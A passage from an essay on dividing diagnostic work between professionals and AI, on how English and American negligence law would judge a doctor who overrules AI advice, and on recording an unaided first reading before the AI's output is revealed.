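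One response is to divide cases between the professional and the AI instead of having both work on each one. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the 2023 radiologist experiment, and the physician Eric Topol called for a clear separation of roles in an editorial that RSNA (2025) summarised. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested such a division outside medicine. They asked online participants to judge whether statements were true, with or without seeing the probability that GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, gave of each being true.

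Participants were right 68.9% of the time alone and 72.3% of the time when they saw the AI's probability, slightly below the AI's own 73.3%. The best design let the AI decide the statements on which its probability was close to 0 or 1, and sent the uncertain ones to people. Hiding the AI's probability from those people barely changed the design's accuracy, which was 74.9% with the probability shown and 74.7% with it hidden, a difference that could easily be chance.

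The participants' evidence was nearly independent of the AI's, yet the gain over the AI alone was less than two points. Independent evidence helps little if the person is not very accurate. The gain shrinks further with a better model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the researchers predict that the share of statements worth sending to people falls from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over full automation from 2.3 points to 0.4. They calculated these figures from the behaviour of the earlier participants, who were untrained. A specialist with years of practice and access to the patient should have more to add, but may not always.

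### Where AI alone may do better

If AI working alone outperforms both doctors and doctors using AI, protecting the doctor's judgment may lead to avoidable deaths. That is the implication of *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a viewpoint published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 and excerpted on the website of the investment firm Khosla Ventures. Its four authors, who include the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla, argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They think a physician who stays involved to correct such a system will probably make its performance worse.

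Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes evidence on how people and AI perform together and separately. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that pairing people with AI helped when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person reduced the AI's accuracy when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians with AI did not outperform AI alone. In a comparison using difficult real cases, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.

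Even a conscientious doctor sometimes overrules the software when it is right. If she does this more often than she corrects its mistakes, her involvement leaves patients worse off overall. In the cancer example, giving the radiologist the last word on every disagreement would miss 50 more cancers per 1,000 than following the software. A law that protected her decisions to overrule the software would also protect the ones that led to those extra missed cancers.

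The American Medical Association (AMA) disagrees. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that its chief executive, John Whyte, said physicians have to be in the loop and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. In the same week, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework for the physician's role. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, the framework makes physicians responsible for patients' trust and for clinical judgment, but aims "not to preserve every task physicians perform today".

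Whyte may be right that medicine is more than diagnosis, but this does not answer the *JAMA* argument about diagnosis, because a doctor can comfort a patient and explain the options without having the power to overrule a better reading of the scan. His objection to the evidence is stronger. He pointed out that some of the cited studies were simulations and that some contradict the paper's conclusions, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on *Wired*.

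The viewpoint concedes that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and that liability and regulation limit tests of AI alone in real clinics. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an AI company that his co-author Neal Khosla runs. These financial interests are a reason to check the evidence carefully, but not to dismiss it.

The physician Robert Wachter accepts more of the argument than Whyte does. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he agrees that AI will often beat doctors when it works from a curated set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He doubted whether AI could obtain those facts from patients, who often don't know which details matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when lay people described a case to it than when researchers supplied a written summary.

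Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler reply, in the same post, that the lay people in that study were relaying somebody else's symptoms. They prefer a study of 461 real visits, in which AI questioned patients online and then recommended treatment. The physicians who saw the patients had access to the AI's recommendations but made worse recommendations themselves. This is the best evidence for their position, because it involves real patients and includes doctors with AI help. But it compares only recommendations and doesn't measure what happened to the patients afterwards.

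On tasks where good local evidence shows that AI alone is clearly better, the human should not automatically have the last word. But in most of the comparisons behind the *JAMA* argument, a person sees the AI's answer before deciding, and may be both anchored by it and too sceptical of it. A design with a separate human reading and competent arbitration could do better. Agarwal and Wolitzky's team calculated that even an ideal combination of the participants' assessments with the AI's would reach only 75.3%, barely above their best design. Those participants had already seen the AI's probability, however, so the calculation does not quite settle what an unaided reading would add.

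A hospital that automates a task still needs specialists to read a random sample of cases without AI help, so that it can compare their readings and the AI's with outcomes and check whether the AI is still better. A few hundred readings a year cost far less than reading every case twice.

### Criteria for choosing tasks

The first consideration is whether the human or the AI is more accurate at the task. According to *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), whether pairing them improves or worsens results depends on the type of task and their relative ability. The comparison should test the professionals who do the work, using cases like their own, because an AI that outperforms a trainee may not outperform a specialist.

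A person who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful if her errors are only weakly correlated with the AI's. That is more likely when she has information the AI lacks, such as the patient's history or how he looked on arrival. There is less reason for a separate judgment if she has only the same image as the AI.

High stakes justify spending more time on each case, especially where the harm would be irreversible. A dosing decision whose errors would show up in the next day's blood test needs less protection than a decision to operate. But high stakes also make it more harmful to overrule a correct AI, so they are not in themselves a reason to favour the human's judgment. Where delay is dangerous, staff may have to act on the first competent answer and make the separate assessment afterwards.

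As a rough test, a separate human judgment is worth keeping if the harm it prevents outweighs the burden of the extra readings and delays. The harm prevented is the net number of errors corrected multiplied by the average harm of an error. The net number is the AI errors that the human and the arbiter would correct, minus the right AI answers they would overturn. In the cancer example with uncorrelated errors, an arbiter who is right in 80% of disagreements corrects 120 misses and creates 40, so 80 more cancers are detected per 1,000.

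| Criterion | Head CT for a bleed | Insulin dose in type 2 diabetes | Whether a past case supports a legal argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative accuracy | Each catches some of the other's errors | AI did better in one trial | Uncertain; varies with the model and the lawyer |
| Error correlation | Partial: thickened membrane can fool both | Unknown | High if the lawyer reads only the AI's summary |
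| Stakes | Death or disability | Usually modest for each change, but very low blood sugar is dangerous | The client may lose the case |
| Reversibility | Often none | Usually good | Good before filing, poor after judgment |
| Time available | Minutes | Days | Hours or days |
| Information the AI lacks | Earlier scans, symptoms, current drugs | Illness, missed meals | The client's full facts and aims |

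There is a strong case for having a radiologist read the head scan independently of the software. The radiologist and the software make partly different mistakes, there is usually time for a reading of a few minutes, and the patient's history can change what a faint band probably means. A repeat scan can often settle a disagreement. If later data showed that the software was much more accurate than the radiologist and that arbiters mostly sided with the wrong reader, the department should drop the separate reading.

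Routine insulin adjustments have much less need of an independent human judgment. Medical Economics describes a 2023 randomised trial in which patients who used a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Blood sugar readings soon reveal a poor dose, so having a doctor work out every dose separately would mostly cause delay. The doctor's judgment is more useful for deciding whether a patient should be in the programme at all, for example after he starts vomiting or stops eating.

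The fact-checking experiment is the nearest evidence for the legal task, but its participants were untrained, so it is weak evidence about lawyers. A lawyer doesn't need independent judgment to find out whether a cited case exists, because she can check a reliable database. She does need it to decide whether the case supports her argument, because an AI summary can describe a real case fluently but leave out the fact that decided it. For the few cases her argument depends on, she should read the full decision and write down what it decided before she opens the summary. For minor citations on an undisputed point, she can read the summary first and check it against the source.

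## How a court judges a professional who departs from AI advice

A radiologist who reads a scan herself will sometimes reject the AI's finding. If she is wrong and the patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether rejecting it was negligent. No court in England or the United States appears to have ruled on this yet. Few AI liability cases of any kind have reached the courts, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a July 2026 briefing by the law firm Burges Salmon. For now, the best guide is how judges have treated doctors who disagreed with other doctors.

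### The English test

The first half of the Bolam–Bolitho test comes from Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957). A patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors didn't use relaxant drugs or restraints to control the convulsions. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether these precautions were wise. The patient lost after the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in his field accepts as proper, even if others would do something else.

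A judge cannot find negligence just because the patient's experts were more persuasive, as the House of Lords confirmed in Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority (1984). The responsible body of professional opinion can also be very small. In De Freitas v O'Brien (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted the practice of about eleven specialist spinal surgeons, out of more than a thousand surgeons who might have treated such a patient.

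The second half comes from the House of Lords' *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy suffered catastrophic brain damage after his breathing failed and his heart stopped. The hospital admitted that its doctor should have come to see him (PolyU's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority 1997 (House of Lords)*). But she said that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, so the case depended on whether that choice would have been negligent. The Lords held that a body of expert opinion protects a doctor only if it has a logical basis. Where the decision involves weighing risks against benefits, the experts must have compared them and reached a defensible conclusion. The Lords thought the choice not to insert a tube was defensible, and the family lost.

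A judge applying this test to a doctor who rejected AI advice would ask what the doctor did and why, whether responsible colleagues would have done the same, and whether their reasons are sound. The AI's output counts as part of the information a responsible doctor would have considered, like a blood test or a letter from another hospital, and not as the opinion of one of those colleagues.

Advice to patients follows a different rule. In Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), an obstetrician had not warned a woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The UK Supreme Court held that a doctor must tell the patient about reasonable alternatives and material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. It is no defence that other doctors would have kept quiet. 12KBW (2017), a barristers'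 chambers, describes a later case in which the Court of Appeal overturned the decision of a judge who had applied Bolam to a patient's right to information about risks.

The Supreme Court limited Montgomery in McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board (2023). A cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a man who later died, because she did not think they were suitable for him. The court held that the Bolam test determines which treatments count as reasonable alternatives. The doctor must tell the patient about all of those, including any she would not choose herself.

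A doctor who reasonably thinks an AI-recommended treatment is unsuitable does not have to offer it. If she thinks it is reasonable but prefers another, she must discuss the recommended treatment with the patient. Neither case settles whether she must also say that the recommendation came from AI. Mentioning it is safer, since many patients would want to know.

### The American doctrine

American malpractice law is mostly state law, and states disagree about what makes a minority medical view respectable. In Jones v. Chidester (1992), a surgeon used a tourniquet during an operation on a man's leg, and the man suffered nerve damage. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that where medical authority is divided, a doctor is not liable for following a course of treatment that a considerable number of recognised and respected professionals advocate. The court refused to say how many is "considerable",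 but it required the defendant to prove that a second school of thought exists.

The Texas Supreme Court had rejected that kind of counting in Hood v. Phillips (1977), a case about a surgeon who operated on a patient's neck to treat emphysema. It asked instead whether a reasonable and prudent doctor would have undertaken the treatment in the same or similar circumstances. A Texas surgeon's defence therefore depends on whether the treatment was reasonable, however many or few doctors support it. In Pennsylvania, a surgeon who has good reasons for a treatment that few other doctors support can't use the two-schools defence, although she can still argue that she met the ordinary standard of care.

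The American Law Institute approved a restatement on medical malpractice in 2024. Its restatements influence courts but do not bind them. The new one measures a doctor by the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers would regard as competent in the circumstances. Customary practice is still strong evidence of competence but no longer defines it. This moves the general standard towards the Texan approach and makes it easier for a patient's lawyer to argue that a common habit, such as dismissing a particular kind of AI flag without a second look, was never competent.

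### Choosing a treatment and reading an image

Under both countries' doctrines, two competent doctors can disagree and both be acting properly. This makes sense for treatments, since one surgeon may have good reasons to operate on a slipped disc and another may have good reasons to wait. It makes less sense when doctors disagree about whether the bright band on the head scan is blood, because only one of them can be right.

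The leading English authority on this problem is the Court of Appeal's *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999). Screeners had reported four cervical smears from three women as negative. All three women went on to develop invasive cancer and needed surgery that included a hysterectomy. The health authority's experts testified that a competent screener could have made the same reports. The court agreed that Bolam applies in general to screeners, because they exercise skill and judgment, but said that it has no application to findings of fact, even when experts disagree about them. It split the case into three questions:

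1. What was there to see on the slide?
2. Could a screener exercising reasonable care have failed to see it?
3. Could a competent screener who was aware of it have treated the slide as negative?

The judge hears the experts, then decides the first question on the balance of probabilities. The other two questions concern the standard of care, where a body of professional opinion can still help the defendant.

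In Mrs Penney's case, that help was not enough. The experts agreed that her slide was not normal and contained four or five groups of altered cells. They also agreed that a screener should report a smear as negative only with "absolute confidence" and should pass a doubtful one to a checker. Nobody could explain how a screener in 1993 might have told precancerous changes from harmless inflammation. The trial judge concluded that the defence experts could not logically accept the "absolute confidence" rule and also excuse this screener, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision.

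The health authority made two other arguments that defendants in AI cases are likely to repeat. It cited national standards under which a screener might miss 5–15% of abnormal smears. The court accepted that some mistakes are inevitable and that not every mistake is negligent, but it found those figures consistent with a finding of negligence over this slide. The authority also argued that referring every doubtful smear would overwhelm the programme. Both the trial judge and the court found this unconvincing because a missed cancer could kill, while a false alarm usually meant another smear.

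In the same case, a laboratory in Birmingham later reviewed another of the women's slides and also reported it as negative. The judge gave this little weight because he had no evidence of how the laboratory had done the review and thought it was probably only a rapid rescreening. A court may likewise give little weight to a radiologist's argument that the AI also found nothing, unless someone can show what the AI can detect.

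Eighteen years later, a High Court judge objected to applying Bolam to diagnosis at all. In Muller v King's College Hospital, summarised by Shires (2017) in *Marking the boundaries of Bolam*, a pathologist examined a biopsy from a wound on a man's foot and diagnosed a non-malignant ulcer. About eight months later, a second biopsy revealed a malignant melanoma, which had spread to his lymph nodes. Mr Justice Kerr called this a "pure diagnosis" case, with no risks and benefits to weigh, and said that experts who disagree about whether such an error was negligent "cannot both be right". He thought the judge should simply decide which expert to prefer. But *Penney* bound him, so he accepted with some regret that he could reject the defence expert's opinion only if it was untenable. Braithwaite (2017) explains in *A review of recent clinical negligence cases* that he did reject it, because the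 expert had used the wrong legal test and not because of his medical logic.

The two approaches differ less than Kerr's regret suggests. He said himself that asking whether a diagnosis accorded with a respectable body of opinion is indistinguishable in practice from asking whether a professional using reasonable skill and care would make the same error. The approaches do differ in how much a supportive expert helps the doctor. In a treatment case, an expert who says "many of us would have done this" and gives a sensible reason has usually won the case for the doctor. In a diagnosis case, the judge first decides what the image shows, and the expert then has to explain why a competent reader could have got it wrong.

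Many wrong readings pass that test. In *Brady v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (High Court, 2020), a consultant radiologist reported that a mass in a woman's abdomen was most likely dead fatty tissue. The judge decided, with hindsight, that it had probably been an infection. He still found the report reasonable, because the features on the scan fitted the diagnosis and the radiologist had considered alternatives and conveyed how sure he was by writing "most likely". A second radiologist could not name a diagnosis from a later scan. She described what she saw, called for urgent further evaluation and discussed the possibilities with the surgeon. The judge called her report sub-optimal but did not find her negligent.

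American courts have recognised the same distinction. In D'Angelis v. Zakuto (1989), Pennsylvania's Superior Court, an intermediate appeals court, held that the two-schools defence, which covers doctors who choose between accepted treatments, did not apply to a claim that a doctor had failed to diagnose an illness. A radiologist in Pennsylvania can still argue that a competent colleague could have made the same error, but she probably can't end the case by proving that a considerable number of radiologists would have made it. The distinction matters less in Texas, where the test has always been what a reasonable and prudent doctor would do.

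The distinction also applies to other professions, since English courts judge solicitors by a similar standard. Advising a client to settle when an AI tool predicts victory at trial is like choosing a treatment, because responsible solicitors could differ. Deciding whether an earlier case held what the AI's summary claims is more like reading a slide, because the judge can check by reading the case, even if the solicitor's colleagues disagree about it.

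### The Taskforce's statement of July 2026

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has considered how these older rules apply to AI. Its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and most senior civil judge in England and Wales (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The taskforce considers that professionals face the same question about whether and how to use an AI tool as they do with any other tool available to them.

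Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*, another law firm's briefing, lists the taskforce's three examples of professionals who might be negligent for not using AI. In the first, a radiologist doesn't use a system that is extremely effective at finding cancerous tumours and available at a reasonable cost. In the second, an auditor doesn't use AI to look for fraud among so many similar transactions that people could not check them individually. In the third, a solicitor doesn't advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing large volumes of documents. Clyde & Co connects the radiologist example to Bolitho, because she is most exposed to a negligence claim if her decision not to use the system does not withstand logical analysis.

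The example does not quite cover a radiologist who runs the software, looks at the flag and disagrees, because all three professionals in it failed to use the tool. The reasoning might still apply to her. If it can be illogical to leave an excellent tool switched off, it can also be illogical to disregard its result for no reason. But a radiologist who disagrees after looking carefully is exercising the oversight that the taskforce asks for elsewhere in the statement. It warns that professionals risk a finding of negligence if they don't understand a tool well enough or don't exercise appropriate oversight of its output, and there would be no point in that oversight if they could never disagree with the tool.

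The taskforce also stresses that what counts as reasonable skill and care changes over time, as once-rare techniques become normal. A doctor's decision to overrule the software may therefore meet the standard in 2026 but fall short of it if made for the same reasons in 2036.

### Whether the shield lasts as AI use spreads

Suppose that by 2036 most radiologists accept nearly every flag the software raises, published data show that it is more accurate than they are, and a minority still overrules it fairly often. In Pennsylvania, a doctor in that minority could lose the two-schools defence, even in a treatment case, solely because the doctors who agreed with her were too few to count as "considerable". In England and Texas, a small minority can still be a responsible one, so the dispute would be about the minority's reasons for overruling the software.

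Those reasons would have to address the accuracy data. An expert who defended giving the radiologist the last word without having considered the extra cancers this would miss would fail Bolitho's requirement to compare risks and benefits. Berz cites Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority (1999) as an earlier example of English courts scrutinising a doctor who did not use available diagnostic technology. Even a small chance of serious harm in such a case can make a decision not to refer the patient logically indefensible.

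Much therefore depends on how the minority describes its practice. "We trust our own eyes" would probably not be defensible against good data in favour of the software. If the doctors instead say that they look at every flag, and overrule it when the finding resembles a known false alarm and the patient's history supports them, their practice could remain defensible for a very long time, because a doctor can follow it while fully accepting that the software is better on average.

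Helling v. Carey (1974) is a more drastic American precedent. Ophthalmologists treated a young woman for several years before they tested the pressure in her eyes, when she was 32. By then, glaucoma had permanently damaged her sight. The profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court held the doctors negligent anyway, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. On that reasoning, a practice can be negligent even if the whole profession follows it, so the support of a respectable minority would not protect a professional.

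Helling puts professionals at less risk than it appears to. Few other courts have followed it, and Washington's legislature passed a statute the next year meant to restore the professional standard, though the state's Supreme Court later held that the statute had not entirely displaced the decision. The case also concerned a pressure test, which is inexpensive and harmless, so the closest equivalent is a second look or a repeat scan after an AI flags something. Operating on an AI's recommendation is expensive and can harm the patient. Helling could support a duty to check when the software disagrees with the professional, but it gives little support to a duty to follow the software's recommendation.

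Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require the use of machines in some areas of diagnosis, once they were demonstrably better than people. Berz replies that the law is concerned with the particular patient, and that average accuracy is only one factor. She argues that a doctor should be liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation only if the tool has regulatory approval, is endorsed by a body such as NICE, suits the patient, and gives an output that the doctor can interpret in clinical terms. A recommendation that nobody can question is a poor basis for requiring a doctor to comply. No court has adopted her proposed conditions, although the taskforce has a similar concern about whether professionals understand their tools.

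A professional's argument against relying on the software's average accuracy is strongest when the software does worse on cases like hers. Suppose a hospital's radiologists and its software have disagreed on 200 head scans, and the software was right on 120 of them, or 60%. Fifty of the disagreements were about faint bands along the tentorium, and the software was right on only 15 of those, or 30%. A radiologist looking at such a band has good reason to trust her own reading, even though the software is right in most disagreements. But the records would badly damage her defence if the software had been right on 35 of the 50 bands.

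A good average does not settle a case in the professional's favour either. In *Penney*, an acceptable rate of error did not excuse a particular error. Likewise, a doctor's excellent record when overruling the software would not excuse a careless decision to overrule it.

Part of Berz's reply is less convincing. She says that a patient would have to show that the AI was better than the particular doctor, since a system that beats the average doctor may not beat this one. But as Berz herself explains, English negligence law holds everyone to the standard of a reasonably competent professional. A below-average radiologist cannot ask for a lower standard, so if the software is better than most of her colleagues, not knowing how she compared with it should not help her. Berz's point may help an exceptional specialist, whose record gives her a real reason to trust her own reading. It also gets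 weaker as evidence about individual performance improves, because a department that records first answers and outcomes will know which of its doctors beat the software and on which tasks.

### A surgeon who declines an operation

In a hypothetical case, a 48-year-old woman has a slipped disc that presses on a nerve, causing severe leg pain and slight weakness in one foot. A decision-support tool recommends an operation within a week. The surgeon recommends six weeks of physiotherapy first, because many such patients improve without surgery and she has a lung condition that makes an anaesthetic riskier. The weakness becomes permanent, and she sues.

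In England, the Bolam test applies to this kind of disagreement. The surgeon needs evidence that a responsible body of spinal surgeons would have waited with a patient like her, and that these surgeons have weighed the risk to the nerve against the risks of surgery. The tool's recommendation shows that operating was an option, but it doesn't show that waiting was unreasonable.

*Brady* also helps a surgeon who rejects AI advice. The judge readily accepted that many surgeons would have biopsied the woman's abdominal mass, but that was not the question he had to decide. A Quarterly Medical Law Review (2020) case note reports that the claim over the missing biopsy failed because it was reasonable for the surgeon to have taken a second opinion from doctors at another hospital. A surgeon who is unsure about rejecting the AI's advice could also get a second opinion.

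He could still lose if he had not noticed the weak foot, or if the experts agreed that weakness of this kind calls for urgent surgery. The AI's recommendation would then strengthen the case against him, because it would show that he had the relevant information. But his conduct would have been negligent even without the recommendation.

The consent claim may be more dangerous for the doctor. If he thought early surgery was a reasonable option, under Montgomery he had to discuss it and its risks with the patient, even if he thought physiotherapy was better. If he reasonably thought that the lung condition ruled surgery out, under McCulloch he did not have to offer it.

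In Pennsylvania, the surgeon would try to prove that a considerable number of respected surgeons favour waiting, which should not be hard for a common condition with an established conservative treatment. In Texas, he would argue that a reasonable and prudent surgeon would have waited. He has a good chance in both states. His position would be worse if the AI had recommended waiting and he had performed an unusual operation, because he would need support for the operation itself.

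Even if he was negligent, the woman has to prove that his negligence caused her weakness. Suppose that 45 in 100 patients like her regain full strength after early surgery, and 30 in 100 do so with physiotherapy. An English court would probably find that she would have been left with the weakness anyway, since even with surgery her chance of regaining full strength was below 50%. In Gregg v Scott (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient merely for a reduced chance of a good outcome. Texas courts take a similar approach under Kramer v. Lewisville Memorial Hospital (1993). In Pennsylvania, her claim could reach a jury, because under Hamil v. Bashline (1978) expert evidence that the negligence increased the risk of harm can be enough for the jury to decide whether it was a substantial cause.

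If her consent claim is that she was never told about the operation, she must also show that she would have chosen it. Even then, on these figures, the operation would probably not have worked.

### A radiologist who rejects a correct flag

The other case is that of the man on a blood thinner whose radiologist rejected a correct flag and reported no bleed.

An English judge would work through the three questions from *Penney*. The first is what the scan showed, and the later scan confirmed that the band was blood. The second is whether a careful radiologist could have failed to see the band. This radiologist saw it, and the flag marked it, so she can't argue that it was too faint to notice. That leaves the third question, whether a competent radiologist who was aware of the band could have reported no bleed.

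Her best precedent is *Brady*. Thickened membrane and a thin layer of blood can look alike, and she had thought about the difference. If her expert can point to features that suggested membrane, such as an identical band on a scan from the year before, her mistake may well have been reasonable. The flag does not prove it was unreasonable, because the software is known to flag thickened membrane by mistake.

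The patient's lawyers would rely on *Penney* and argue that the radiologist knew the two could look alike, had no reliable way to tell them apart on this scan, and gave a definite answer anyway. The "absolute confidence" rule does not automatically apply to her, because it was the agreed standard for screeners, who were not trained to diagnose doubtful slides and whose job was to pass them on. A consultant radiologist's job is to diagnose. Even so, the court's comparison of the two possible errors counts against her, because a missed bleed in a man on a blood thinner can kill him, while a repeat scan a few hours later would have been a minor burden.

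She could answer that false alarms about bleeding are dangerous too, since stopping the blood thinner can cause a stroke. That answers a claim that she should have reported a definite bleed, but it doesn't explain why she expressed no doubt. She could have written that the band was probably thickened membrane but that she could not exclude a thin bleed, and advised a repeat scan before the next dose. That report would have combined a qualification like the first radiologist's "most likely" in *Brady* with a call for further investigation like the second radiologist's.

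On the facts as given, with no earlier scan to compare, she would probably lose on breach because she issued an unqualified report on a high-risk patient. A judge could reach the same result if a junior colleague, rather than the software, had pointed to the band.

In the United States, the respectable-minority doctrine would not help her much, because the dispute is about what the band was and whether a competent radiologist could misread it. In Pennsylvania and Texas, experts would argue about that and a jury would normally decide. The jury would know about the flag, and experiments with mock jurors suggest that people judge a radiologist more harshly for missing something that AI found. Simply copying the software would not have protected her either. Maliha and colleagues report that many American courts are reluctant to excuse malpractice that results from errors by technicians or manufacturers,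 so a doctor who follows a wrong output may have trouble shifting the blame.

To decide causation, a court first asks what the ward would have done with a better report. In *Brady*, the judge found that even if the first radiologist had mentioned infection or cancer, the doctors would probably have waited rather than do a risky biopsy, so the claim would have failed anyway. Here, if the report had said "cannot exclude a thin bleed", the ward would probably have held the next dose and repeated the scan, since both are easy. If ignoring that warning would also have been negligent, the hospital could not defeat the claim by arguing that its ward doctors would have ignored it. That follows from *Bolitho*, where the court asked both what the doctor would have done and what she should have done.

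The man then has to show that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the damage. In England, he recovers full damages if reversing the blood thinner that night would have saved 60 in 100 such patients. If it would have saved 40, he recovers nothing unless he can show that the delay made a definite part of the damage worse. Clyde & Co report that the taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why claimants in AI cases can't use another English rule, material contribution to damage. He might rely on that rule if the bleed and the blood thinner together caused the injury and doctors could not say how much each contributed. The 40% case could still go to the jury in Pennsylvania but would fail in Texas.

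The flag simplifies one part of causation because the software's output is already on file. If the radiologist had never run the software, nobody would know what it would have found. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, notes that the taskforce expects experts to fill some gaps of this kind through experiments. They could run the stored scan through the software, but they would need the version the hospital had at the time, since an update might flag a band that the old version ignored. Even with the output on file, the court may judge the patient's evidence generously and the radiologist's critically if she should have recorded why she rejected the flag and did not.

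## Making an unaided first read before seeing the AI output

The radiologist who rejected the AI's flag on the head scan cannot prove what she thought before she saw the flag. An unaided first read would give her that proof. It is also meant to protect the patient, because the AI output cannot anchor her judgment before she sees it.

For a head scan, the procedure could work like this:

1. The software analyses the scan, but the system hides the result.
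2. The radiologist reads the scan with everything she would normally use, such as earlier scans and the patient's history.
3. She records an answer that someone can compare with the software's: whether there is a bleed, where it is and how sure she is.
4. The system locks the entry and stamps the time. She can add to it later but cannot edit or delete it.
5. The system reveals the software's output.
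6. She looks at the scan again wherever the two answers differ.
7. She records her final answer and gives a reason for any change.

The AI result can be hard to hide. Some software moves suspicious scans to the top of the worklist, so a radiologist who sees that a scan has been moved up can guess what the software found. Locking the first read before she sees the output matters because memory is unreliable. After seeing a flag, she may sincerely believe she had already noticed the finding. The department also needs the locked reads to measure how often radiologists change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the output.

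Virtual Radiologic (vRad), an American company whose radiologists read scans remotely, uses the AI's output only after the radiologist has signed the report. Its chief medical officer, Ben Strong, described the process to Carey in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* Language models help check whether the report includes the critical finding. If the report and the AI's output differ, another radiologist arbitrates and sends the case back for a second look, but the original radiologist decides whether to amend the report.

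A signed report may reach the ward, and the patient's doctors may act on it, before anyone compares it with the AI's output. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* describes a hospital where residents on night shifts wrote preliminary reports on brain scans without AI, and a senior radiologist added the AI results the next morning. With that delay, the 70-year-old man on a blood thinner could have gone home before the comparison. For urgent scans, the output should appear as soon as the radiologist locks her entry.

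### Where the idea comes from

In experiments that Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger published in 2000, people estimated the dates of historical events, saw an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. They generally gave their own estimate more weight than the adviser's. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not for the adviser's.

People who see a number before forming a view tend to give estimates too close to it. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. A radiologist may anchor on the software's answer in the same way if she sees it first, but if she records her own answer first, she may anchor on that instead.

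Forensic scientists developed a similar procedure to stop a suspect's fingerprints or DNA from influencing how they interpret crime scene evidence. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that examiners had let features of Mayfield's prints influence what they saw in the unclear print from Madrid.

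In 2008, Dan Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking, in which a DNA analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's profile. In 2015, Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed a broader version, linear sequential unmasking, which lets examiners revise their first interpretation but restricts the changes and requires them to document each one.

Forensic practice is only partly helpful as a guide for medicine. A forensic analyst has little reason to let a suspect's DNA profile change her interpretation of a crime-scene sample, because the profile is not an opinion about what the sample contains. A doctor has more reason to revise her reading of a scan after seeing an AI output, which is a second opinion on the same scan and sometimes a better one than hers. Forensic practice therefore supports having the doctor record her first view, but it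 is a poor reason to restrict her from changing it.

### What happens when researchers vary the order

The Nottingham and chest X-ray experiments compared reading with AI to reading without it, so they cannot show whether a first read helps. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their own.

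The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answers agreed with it on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for those who saw its answers from the start. The gap looks small partly because most findings were absent from most X-rays. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who answered first also reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the other group. For findings that need immediate care, the figures were 65% and 67%, perhaps because the radiologists took more trouble over those.

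Fogliato and colleagues also looked at the findings they expected experts to disagree about least. On these, the radiologists who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). With only 19 radiologists, chance could explain both gaps. Across all findings, accuracy was 90% with a first read and 91% without one, and the AI alone scored 94%.

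The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, including about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. Their final answers were therefore almost the same as their unaided ones. They also seemed surer than the other group when they disagreed with the AI. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group.

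Breast radiologists gave up their first answers much more readily in a newer experiment led by Pesapane and described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists read 200 mammography examinations, half of which showed cancer. Without telling them, the researchers moved 30% of the AI's BI-RADS categories by one step, which made the errors plausible.

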